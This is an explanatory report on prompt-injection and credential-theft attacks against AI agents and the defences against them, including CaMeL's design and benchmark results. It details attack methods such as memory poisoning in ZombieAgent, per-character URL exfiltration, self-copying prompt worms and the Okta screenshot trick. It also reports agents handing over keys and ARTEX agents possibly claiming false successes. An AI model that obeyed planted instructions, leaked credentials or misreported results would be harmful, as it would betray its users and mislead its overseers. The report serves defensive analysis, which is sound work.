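Coding agents can find more valuable credentials, such as a developer's cloud keys. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Instructions in tiny print on a web page told the agent to collect the user's keys for Amazon's cloud. Antigravity's file tools were blocked from opening the file that held the keys, but the block didn't cover shell commands, so the agent used one to read the file. It then sent the keys to a public logging site on Antigravity's default list of approved domains.

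A link can also act as a credential if anyone who has it can download a file without logging in. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. When the user opened one of these emails, images in it could leak data, including OneDrive links of this kind.

An attacker who steals a credential this way returns to the identity stage. He may have begun with only the ability to send an email or publish a web page, but he now holds a credential that works without the agent. The injection needs to succeed only once, because improving the agent's guardrails afterwards doesn't revoke the stolen key, and the key's owner may not know it has leaked. According to AgentWiki, in an attack on the coding tool Cline, text in the title of a bug report influenced an AI system that sorted such reports, and the attacker obtained credentials for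 publishing software, which led to a malicious release.

### Planted text in documents and in memory

An attacker can also keep influencing the agent itself by planting text that it will read again. Text in a stored document takes effect only when a search retrieves it, so it may go unused for months, but any employee whose assistant searches that store could trigger it. Staff who delete the document may also have to remove it from the search index, which can hold a separate copy.

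Text in an agent's memory usually affects only one user, but it doesn't have to match a question to take effect. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that an attacker could use prompt injection to create false memories, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI closed the report as a safety issue rather than a security one. He submitted a full demonstration in June.

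When a user asked ChatGPT to look at a malicious website or image, ChatGPT saved the instructions planted there as a memory. From then on, it sent both sides of every conversation, including new chats, to Rehberger's server. TechSpot reports that the attack did not work on ChatGPT's web version and that Rehberger had tested it only in the Mac app.

OpenAI's fix in September 2024 stopped the app from leaking data through images, the method Rehberger had used. Candid.Technology notes that websites and untrusted documents could still write to memory, so an attacker who found another way to extract data could persist in the same way.

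### ZombieAgent and remote control

A year later, researchers at the security company Radware found another way to get data out of ChatGPT. By then ChatGPT could connect to services such as Gmail, and OpenAI had added two protections. Once a chat had used one of these connections, it couldn't use memory, and ChatGPT couldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a demonstration that got around both protections by having ChatGPT read its memory first and use the connection afterwards, which was still allowed.

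The victim shared a file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. The first was to look for an email with a certain subject whenever the user wrote a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. Because the attacker's orders were in the email rather than in memory, an attacker could in principle change them by sending another email with the same subject, without the victim opening a malicious file again. This method controls the agent remotely through content it fetches, and the traffic would look to a network monitor like an assistant checking its user's mail.

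OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Radware got around this by supplying a list of complete addresses, one for each letter and digit, and having ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the data. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had used a similar method against Anthropic's Claude and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed that vulnerability.

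Radware reported its findings in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware's post gives a 100% success rate for an improved version but not the number of trials. It also describes changing a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that doesn't require sending any data out.

### Instructions that copy themselves

ZombieAgent could spread through the attacker's server. ChatGPT sent the server addresses from the victim's inbox, and the server, not ChatGPT, mailed the malicious message to each of them. Blocking that server would have stopped the spread.

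A self-copying prompt doesn't need a server because it instructs the agent to include the same instructions in what it sends. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated this with a simulated mailbox, where an assistant read an email, looked up the user's contacts and composed a copy of the email to each one. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes Morris II, a later research worm that spread between AI email assistants through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The planted message enters an assistant's document store, a search later adds it to the context of a new email, and the model repeats the instructions in the text it writes. The recipient's assistant then stores that text too.

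*AgentWorm* presents its attack as the first to carry out the whole sequence of infection, persistence and spread over several further hops in an agent ecosystem of realistic size. The attack's instructions look like routine coordination updates, which agents have reason to accept. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that moves between agent frameworks without human action, through files that the agents reread. Both are research systems, and neither is evidence that criminals have released such a worm.

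Whether a worm grows depends on how many new agents each infected one infects. If an infected agent writes to *n* contacts, a share *v* of them use an assistant that reads the message, and each assistant obeys with probability *s*, the average is

*R* = *n* × *v* × *s*

If a user has 50 contacts, a fifth of them use such an assistant, and each assistant has a 2% chance of obeying the message, *R* is 0.2 and the worm soon dies out. If that chance is 20%, *R* is 2 and the number of new infections doubles at each step until the worm starts reaching agents it has already infected. A modest improvement in a model's resistance can therefore determine whether a worm spreads or dies out. But *s* is an average, and the agents inside one company often run the same model with the same settings. A message that works on one will probably work on most of the others, so a worm that would die out among the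 public could still spread through that company.

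## Limits on what a manipulated agent can do

Training and filters make an agent less likely to obey planted text, but some attempts will still succeed. Other defences therefore limit what the surrounding software lets a misled model do. The most thorough is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

### How CaMeL carries out a request

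CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model can call tools but reads only the user's request, while the quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answers in named slots. The privileged model can then have the program display the slot "email summary 1", for example, without reading the summary itself.

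The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to copy the address from the notes, and an attacker who can edit the notes can replace it with his own. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it takes only the steps the user asked for. The split protects the control flow (which calls the agent makes, and in what order) but not the data flow (the values passed to those calls).

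CaMeL protects both. Suppose an employee of the retailer asks the support agent to refund customers whose parcels the carrier has marked as lost. Under the design that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the request would go through four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the new mail, gets an order number from each message, looks up the order and, if the parcel is lost, issues a refund and sends a reply. The model writes all of this before anyone opens an email.
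2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code outside both models, runs the program. Where the program needs something from an email, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for a value of a fixed type, such as an order number.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their labels, so an order number taken from a stranger's email still counts as the stranger's.
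4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, this is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy might allow replies only to addresses that came from the order database. For other addresses, the application can ask the employee.

DeepMind calls the labels "capabilities", but they are tags on data, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense grants access to a file.

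A hidden request for recent orders now has no effect, because the program has no step that sends a list of orders to anyone. The stranger can still supply a false order number and trigger a refund on somebody else's lost parcel. Only a policy written by the retailer can stop that.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) lists 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings: an office, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing each task with each attack goal in its setting gives 949 combinations. Testers report how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

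The DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later reruns by other groups support the security claim but show a large loss in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. The comparison may be unfavourable to CaMeL because it comes from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL to its own test setup. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off and on, which shows where much of the loss comes from.

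| Setting and source | Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, 16 tasks run three times (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Same | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack, 21 tasks (*Language-Based Agent Control*) | Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Same | GPT 5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Same | Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

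Fixing the plan in advance reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, even without policies. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a file can decide to open another file, but CaMeL can only follow branches that its program already contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to this restriction. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL without policies lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

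The policies reduce task completion further because some tasks need the flow of data that the policies are meant to block. Three of the bank tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents. A strict policy prevents text from a file from determining a payment, whoever wrote the file.

In return, the policies stopped very few attacks in these tests. Garby and colleagues sorted the bank's 144 combinations of task and attack and found that 97 need a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Fixing the plan defeats nearly all of those attacks without any policy. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with policies off and in none of 588 with policies on. These figures alone don't justify switching the policies off, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed. An attacker who knew he was facing CaMeL would stop trying to add steps and would instead change a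 value, such as the account number on an invoice, and only a policy can stop that change.

AgentDojo is also becoming too easy to show what CaMeL adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues modified it for groups of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn that this does not mean the model is immune to attackers who adapt.

One kind of attack remains unsolved. If a user asks an agent to make the payment described in a file, and an attacker has rewritten the file, the payment is both what the user requested and what the attacker wants. The DeepMind researchers place this case outside CaMeL's scope.

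### Repairs and extensions

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A coordinator received a request to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a second agent read the applicant database, and a third sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request and planned an extra email to the attacker.

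Their repair sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the repair. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

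Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. Their system checks the whole plan before it runs, using rules such as

AG( send_money ⇒ ¬( recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted ) )

AG means "at every point on every path through the plan", and a tainted value is one derived from an untrusted source. Other rules set the order of steps. For example, an agent must confirm an alert before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the path that broke it and can try again before any tool runs. The method can reject safe plans because it only approximates loops, and it can't check amounts that aren't known until the plan runs. The payment service therefore has to keep a running total to catch the retailer's ten refunds of $180.

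Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes loses a label. For example, a plan might set a marker to "rich" and change it only if a bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change, so the marker gets no label from the balance even though it now reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't normally write the plan, so he would need the planner to produce such code by accident. Garby and colleagues' own interpreter has a machine-checked proof that rules out this kind of leak.

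Agents that operate a computer through its screen are the hardest to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out responses to many possible screens in advance, which took about 41 tool calls per plan, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. This design kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a test of realistic computer tasks. Attackers could no longer add steps, but they could influence which of the planned steps the agent took. For example, if the plan included closing a cookie notice, an advertisement made to look like one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies are little help here because a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

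### Simpler limits

Most companies don't run CaMeL, but they can get part of its protection with less effort by removing one of Willison's three conditions for data theft: untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally. Meta makes this a design requirement in its Rule of Two. According to Meta, an email assistant can comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without real private data, or sending messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

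Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text would still be in its context, so under Meta's definition the agent would also have to lose the ability to change those systems.

| Measure | Untrusted content | Private data | Way to communicate out |
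|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Remains | Remains | Remains if the agent can open web addresses |
| Separate agent for untrusted content | Removed for the agent with tools, if only simple values pass between them | Remains | Remains |
| Sandbox | Remains | Removed, for files kept outside it | Removed, if it has no network access |
| Allow-list for outgoing connections | Remains | Remains | Removed, except through approved sites |
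| Limits on writing to memory | Removed from later sessions only | Remains | Remains |

Read-only tools stop an agent from deleting records or issuing refunds. They don't reliably stop theft, because opening a web address can leak data.

A separate agent for untrusted content works only if it passes on data too simple to contain an instruction, such as an order number or a choice from a fixed list. A planted instruction can survive in a free-text summary, as it did in the test with the job applicants.

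A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on, but it doesn't protect an order database elsewhere if the agent still has a tool for querying it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw's sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, and quotes OpenClaw's warning that it is "not a perfect security boundary". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one reason users leave sandboxes off is that each new capability needs its own configuration.

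Allow-lists for outgoing connections stopped every attack in a small test by Lan and colleagues, but EchoLeak and the attack on Antigravity both sent data through approved services. A company should therefore check whether an outsider could read what the agent sends to each approved destination. A public logging site fails that test even if its owner is reputable. Meta also suggests limiting a travel assistant to web addresses returned by trusted sources, so that it can't open addresses it has constructed itself. This blocks the usual method of hiding data in an address, but Radware's method would still work if an attacker could get his set of addresses onto the trusted list.

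Controls on memory are less tested. The simplest is to block writing to memory once a session contains untrusted text. That would have stopped both SpAIware and ZombieAgent from persisting, but it would also stop an assistant from remembering anything useful about a document its user shared. A less strict rule would store each note with a label of its origin, so that a note taken from a stranger's file would still be marked that way a month later. Peters-Gill and colleagues recommend similar caution for agents that keep their conversation history, since earlier answers may contain untrusted data.

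### What a person approving actions can catch

Many of these designs hand difficult cases to a person. CaMeL asks the user when a policy isn't satisfied, and Meta requires supervision for agents with all three properties. The value of both therefore depends on how often people notice a bad request.

The best current figures come from Claude Code, which by default originally asked before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A high rate is partly to be expected because most commands are safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

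Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The automated classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Combining the two would have barely improved on the classifier alone, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default in August 2026. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers guarding their own company's database might be more careful. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, which suggests that real users also tire of the requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

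People seem to pay more attention to approval requests that cover more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejected plans must come from users who wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Still, the difference suggests that it is better to ask users once about a whole plan than separately about each part. This is practical with a design like CaMeL because the plan is complete before the agent acts.

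The information shown to the person approving an action matters as much as how often he is asked. When the retailer's agent requests approval for a $340 refund, the screen might show the model's summary, which the attacker has in effect written: "Parcel lost, customer asks for store credit to new address." A better screen would take its facts from the order database and the carrier, and show that the credit is going to an address the customer has never used.

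An action should require an employee's approval if it is rare, hard to undo, and possible to judge from facts the attacker doesn't control. A large refund to a new address meets these conditions. Order lookups shouldn't need approval, because they happen hundreds of times a day and an employee couldn't tell from the request whether it was legitimate. Approval gives no protection against an attacker who has stolen the approving employee's session.

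### The retailer's agent under strict limits

The retailer could combine several of these measures, at a price in the work its agent does.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| A model without tools reads each email and returns only an order number and one of six types of request | Hidden instructions reaching the model that calls tools | Handle unusual requests, such as leaving a replacement with a neighbour |
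| Code opens an order only after the customer enters a code sent to the address on that order | Strangers getting other people's details | Help someone who received the item as a gift, or who has lost access to that address |
| Replies use fixed templates and go only to the address on the order | Data theft by email, and fake login links to staff | Answer questions in its own words, or write to the carrier |
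| Refunds go only to the original card, within a daily total | Store credit to an attacker, and many small refunds | Repay a customer whose card account has closed, or clear a backlog after a carrier loses a truckload |
| The agent saves no notes from emails | Planted text that returns in later sessions | Remember that a customer prefers evening deliveries |

These limits are permissions, so they hold however the model responds to an email. The rule about the original card would also thwart the thief using an employee's session, provided the payment service applies it to employees as well as to the agent. Customers can still lie about whether a parcel arrived, as they could before shops used agents.

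The cases in the last column go to an employee, who reads the email and can be deceived like anyone else. The more such cases there are, the less the retailer saves. If nine emails in ten ask where a parcel is, the strict agent can still handle most of them. If half are complicated, the retailer is paying a lot for an agent that mainly sorts emails.

### Whether a limited agent is still worth having

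Critics of strict limits can point out that companies buy agents to handle situations no programmer foresaw, and that a support agent limited to six types of request and a set of templates resembles the web form it replaced. Researchers who work on secure designs largely acknowledge this tradeoff. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a paper that describes its design patterns as deliberately stopping agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

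The test results also support the critics. In *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep data between requests, adding data-flow checks cut completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, while successful attacks fell only from 0.4% to zero. Better models won't necessarily solve this. They write better plans, so planning in advance is less of a drawback, but a policy blocks the same payment whichever model proposed it. Opus 4.8 completed only 6 of the 21 Slack tasks with CaMeL's policies on.

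Other designs reduce task completion much less. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), permission limits reduced it by 13.9 percentage points in a strict mode and 8.6 in an interactive one. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its rules on data flow raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% across five models while reducing successful attacks by 23.7%. For one of those models, Kimi K2.5, the rules were too strict and blocked some safe actions. Part of such a gain in task success may come from stopping attacks, since an agent that follows an attacker often leaves its user's task unfinished.

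Garby and colleagues recovered much of the loss by allowing exceptions. Before any untrusted text arrives, their planner can permit the agent to use a particular value from a file in a payment. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 bank tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attack runs against the agent succeeded, both in a task where the user had told it to follow a file's payment instructions. In tests with the other two models, the agent completed five or six fewer of the 48 tasks without the exceptions.

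The objection is therefore strongest for a general assistant, whose owner wants it to read anything and act on what it reads. No policy can list in advance which strangers' instructions such an assistant should follow. A support agent repeats a few kinds of work, and the retailer can list the exceptions it needs. Limits on that kind of agent mostly block actions the retailer never wanted it to take.

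## Attacks that began with a stolen credential or a missing login

In 2026 Okta ran a test that went from a stolen identity to influence over an agent to use of the agent's tools, the same three stages as in the hypothetical theft that began with a retail employee's copied session. The criminals in the cases below mostly needed fewer steps, because they wanted free use of a model and a working key gave them most of what that required.

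### Okta's test of OpenClaw

People often run OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE studied, on their own computers and send it instructions from a phone through a messaging service such as Telegram. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes a test of OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had given the agent full access to a Mac, including Keychain, Apple's store for passwords and tokens.

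The attacker starts with control of the user's Telegram account, a step Kirk and Daly assumed rather than carried out. OpenClaw treats messages from that account as the owner's orders, so the attacker can immediately direct the agent to use anything it can reach on the computer. The remaining obstacle is the model's training, which usually makes it refuse to send secrets to anyone.

The tester, playing the attacker, asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent praised his caution and displayed a refresh token (used to obtain new access tokens) in a window on the Mac, which he couldn't see from Telegram. He then reset the agent. Its long-term memory was still empty, so it lost all record of displaying the token. When he asked for a screenshot of the desktop, the agent sent one with the token visible.

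Neither request looked like a leak given what the agent knew. An owner may want to see a token on his own screen or get a screenshot of his desktop. Kirk and Daly found that Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation, so the reset probably helped the attacker by removing that caution. If the agent had saved notes about the token, the attacker could have had them deleted or changed. A filter that searched the agent's outgoing text for tokens would have missed this one because it was sent in an image.

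The test harmed nobody. In a real attack, the user might recover the Telegram account and assume the problem was over, while the thief kept using the refresh token until someone revoked it.

Some of Okta's other tests exposed credentials with less effort. When a tester asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, the agent supplied it and then warned that it should be revoked. Another agent, running on Sonnet 4.5, passed on a Wi-Fi password because the user had earlier set the Mac to always allow access to certain Keychain items. A small model without the usual safety training was told only to fill in a form on a mock pie company's website, and it entered all its stored credentials in the email field. One agent made the opposite mistake and refused to explain how it stored a session token until the tester reminded it that this was public information.

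A credential broker would have prevented the screenshot theft, because the agent's computer would have held no token to display. Keychain encrypts secrets but releases them to programs the user has approved, so it didn't prevent the theft. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk similarly advises companies to limit the resources an agent can access. Okta sells software for managing agents' access, so it benefits from this advice, but the advice follows from the test.

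Kirk and Daly do not report how many attempts the screenshot theft took or how often it worked. Kirk told IT Brew that attackers need to work "long and slow", which suggests a hurried attempt would often fail.

### METR's exposed agent

In March 2026 an attacker obtained a provider key from an agent belonging to a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do. According to METR (2026), the researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had deliberately put it on the public internet behind a Google login. The application was vibe coded, meaning that an AI system wrote it from the researcher's descriptions. Its login check failed open, so the application let everyone in when the check stopped working. It gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

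The attacker needed only the server's address, not a credential. METR suspects that he searched public lists of newly issued website certificates for names that suggested AI agents. Several days was ample time to find the server. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that half of Amazon's newly installed decoy AI servers now receive their first attack within 107 minutes.

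The missing login let the attacker give the agents orders as if he were the researcher. He asked one for its model provider key, and it gave him the key. He also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a server remotely, so he could get back in if someone repaired the login page. The provider key worked from anywhere, and over three weeks he used it to run publicly available models, consuming about $600,000 in credits.

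The model developer had given METR those credits for free, so the figure is the value of the stolen use, not an amount METR had to pay. The key belonged to an account for public models only, and METR found no evidence that the attacker had compromised anything else.

METR gives three reasons why its staff did not notice sooner:

- METR's own experiments use models heavily, and tests of unreleased models produce many odd errors, so staff were used to both.
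- The internal usage dashboard did not show all users when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding a rate limit.
- METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill set a natural ceiling, and there was no way to put a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR's attacker also ran up charges slowly for this kind of theft, averaging about $20 a minute. Jet Night's supplier ran them up roughly a hundred times faster, so an alert set to catch that supplier might have missed the theft from METR.

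A login check that failed closed would have kept the attacker out. METR protected its own systems much better. In February 2026, a month before the theft, METR (2026) described phishing-resistant logins, approved devices, a private network, and an internal proxy that checked every request to a model. The researcher's server was outside these protections and held a key that worked directly with the provider. If METR had issued only keys that worked through the proxy, an outsider could not have used the stolen one without also getting into the private network. The researcher would have had to run the agents inside METR's network, which is less convenient. METR has since clarified its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines and now reviews applications before researchers make them public.

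A better-trained model might have refused to reveal the key, but that probably wouldn't have stopped this attacker, because someone who can install an SSH key on a server can usually search the server for the provider key directly.

METR does not name the attacker or the model developer, or say what the attacker used the models for. He may have resold the access.

In May, METR learned from a tip that another group of hackers was targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. METR does not connect this group to the March theft. The hackers used agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to phish staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a database query interface open to the public. A bug in the interface could have exposed unpublished test results, including some sensitive model output stored there by mistake. The hackers briefly tried this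 entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent researcher found and reported it. METR had already taken the interface offline after the tip, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It now keeps its public applications in a separate environment from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one does not expose the other.

### Storm-2139 and the sale of altered AI services

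Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud-based Azure OpenAI Service. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls their network Storm-2139. The details below are Microsoft's allegations.

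The group allegedly began with credentials that Azure customers had publicly exposed. The original complaint, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 955*, alleges that before July 2024 the defendants stole customers' authentication information and used it to access the service and deplete customers' account balances.

The credentials gave the group access to the models, but Microsoft's safeguards still blocked the content buyers wanted. According to Microsoft, members altered what the services could do and resold access, along with detailed instructions for generating forbidden content. Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools, and providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels. The complaint alleges that the defendants sent messages and images as part of the scheme from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024.

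Microsoft's announcement does not explain how the alteration worked. The AI Incident Database mentions reports that the group's software disabled content moderation. If the moderation was a setting in the customer's account, a thief with enough permissions could have switched it off. If Microsoft controlled it, users would have needed prompts that got past it. The instructions suggest that the wording of prompts played some part.

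Customers lost money, and Microsoft says users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A spending cap would have limited the financial losses but would not have protected the celebrities, because making such an image costs only a few cents.

Revoking the exposed credentials would have ended the group's access to those accounts, but a seller with many credentials can switch to another. Microsoft also went after the sellers, and the court let it seize a website that it describes as instrumental to the operation. Members then began to blame one another, and some suspected members sent accusations to Microsoft's lawyers. One message described a service with more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft's account does not confirm that number, and the sender may have wanted to incriminate a rival.

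Microsoft sees this reaction as evidence that legal action deters such groups. The seizure disrupted this group, but the number of sellers of AI accounts grew during 2026, so any wider deterrence was probably small. Microsoft's announcement does not include a total for customers' losses. The company also withheld the identities of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

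### Permiso's decoy account

The security company Permiso had observed a similar business from the victim's side a few months before Microsoft sued. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes Permiso's honeypot, a decoy system for observing intruders. On 25 June 2024, Permiso deliberately posted a key on GitHub for an Amazon cloud account that could use Bedrock.

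Attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Permiso had switched on logging, so it could read both the prompts and the answers. The vast majority were sexual role-play with invented characters, and a small percentage involved child sexual abuse. The attackers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with jailbreaks. Permiso concluded that they were probably running a chatbot service for other people.

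This attack had only two stages. The stolen key gave the attackers access to the model at the key owner's expense, and the jailbreaks made the model produce what the service's users wanted. The attackers did not need the model to call any tools, so limits on tools would have made no difference.

Revoking the key would have stopped the attackers. Amazon notified Permiso of the leak on the day Permiso published the file, but Permiso left the key active to see what would happen. On 1 August Amazon placed the key under a quarantine policy, which did not then block the Bedrock functions the attackers were using. The burst of prompts came within days. The account lost access to Bedrock on 6 August, and on 2 October Amazon extended the policy to several of the functions the attackers had used.

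Amazon told SC Media that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice. That is true, since a careful customer would have cancelled the key in June, but one who relied on the quarantine would have been left with a large bill.

The operators remain unknown. Permiso suspected one chatbot site because its characters appeared in the logs. The site denied involvement and said anyone could copy characters from its open collection. Permiso's researcher agreed the match was not hard evidence.

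### ARTEX and the keys that paid for more theft

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. An operator gives it a target and an objective in plain language. A planning agent then divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents run hacking tools and interpret the results (Columbus Post, *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, 2026). ARTEX has no model of its own, so someone has to pay a model provider for every step the agents take.

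Some operators used stolen API keys to make their victims pay for the attacks. Amazon learned of this through MadPot, its network of decoy servers. CJ Moses reports on the company's security blog that the decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, and that these requests contained the agents' operating memory. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the decoys imitated popular services for accessing language models. Because a model keeps nothing between requests, the program calling it has to send the instructions and the record of earlier work each time. The agents probably mistook the decoys for real services and sent their plans to Amazon.

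In the largest campaign Amazon saw, the attackers did not need a credential to start. Their agents looked for AI applications on the public internet. The records list hundreds of targets, including gateways such as LiteLLM and tools for building AI applications, such as Dify. The agents tried default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed settings files and known software flaws. They also searched public code for leaked keys.

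The agents then extracted the provider keys, prioritizing gateways. An attack on LiteLLM that Microsoft (2026) described in August shows how much an intruder can get from a gateway. The attacker's code read the running gateway's settings and looked for provider keys, the gateway's master key, and its database connection details.

ARTEX's agents tested each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the models that agents used to look for more keys. Amazon called this "a self-sustaining operation", according to Cybernews. The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and to grade each credential by the access it gave.

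Whether such an operation can sustain itself depends on two amounts. Let *v* be the value of the model use that attackers get from an average stolen key before its owner stops them, and *c* the cost of the model use needed to find the next working key. The operation pays for itself if

*v* > *c*

If it costs $5 to find a working key and every owner has a $50 spending cap, each stolen key can pay for finding ten more. The cap protects the owner from a large bill, but it would have to be below $5 to stop the operation, and few companies could work with a cap that low. Closing exposed gateways raises the cost of finding each key, because agents have to search longer.

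The attackers needed a model of their own that would carry out hacking tasks, and they could choose which one to use. They did not have to manipulate their victims' models. An FBI alert of 13 November, quoted by The Vanguard USA (2026), says that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX. It says this is because they are capable, fairly cheap, and have no observable guardrails when the operator presents the work as penetration testing. A stolen OpenAI key can't pay for DeepSeek's models, so many ARTEX users may have paid for their attacks in some other way.

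Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which researches leaked credentials. An ARTEX agent searched a simulated code repository and found eight of the nine planted credentials, including one that the developer had deleted in the next revision, but the model declined to use them. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November, however, an ARTEX agent found a leaked secret belonging to a machine identity and used it to sign in to a company's cloud. Within five minutes of starting its search, the agent was copying data from the store that held the company's other secrets.

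The harm from the key thefts is hard to measure. Amazon stresses that the attackers did not necessarily breach every target in the records. It also could not verify the results that agents claimed on systems outside its monitoring, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports. Agents can report successes they didn't have, so the records are more reliable evidence of the operators' goals than of their results.

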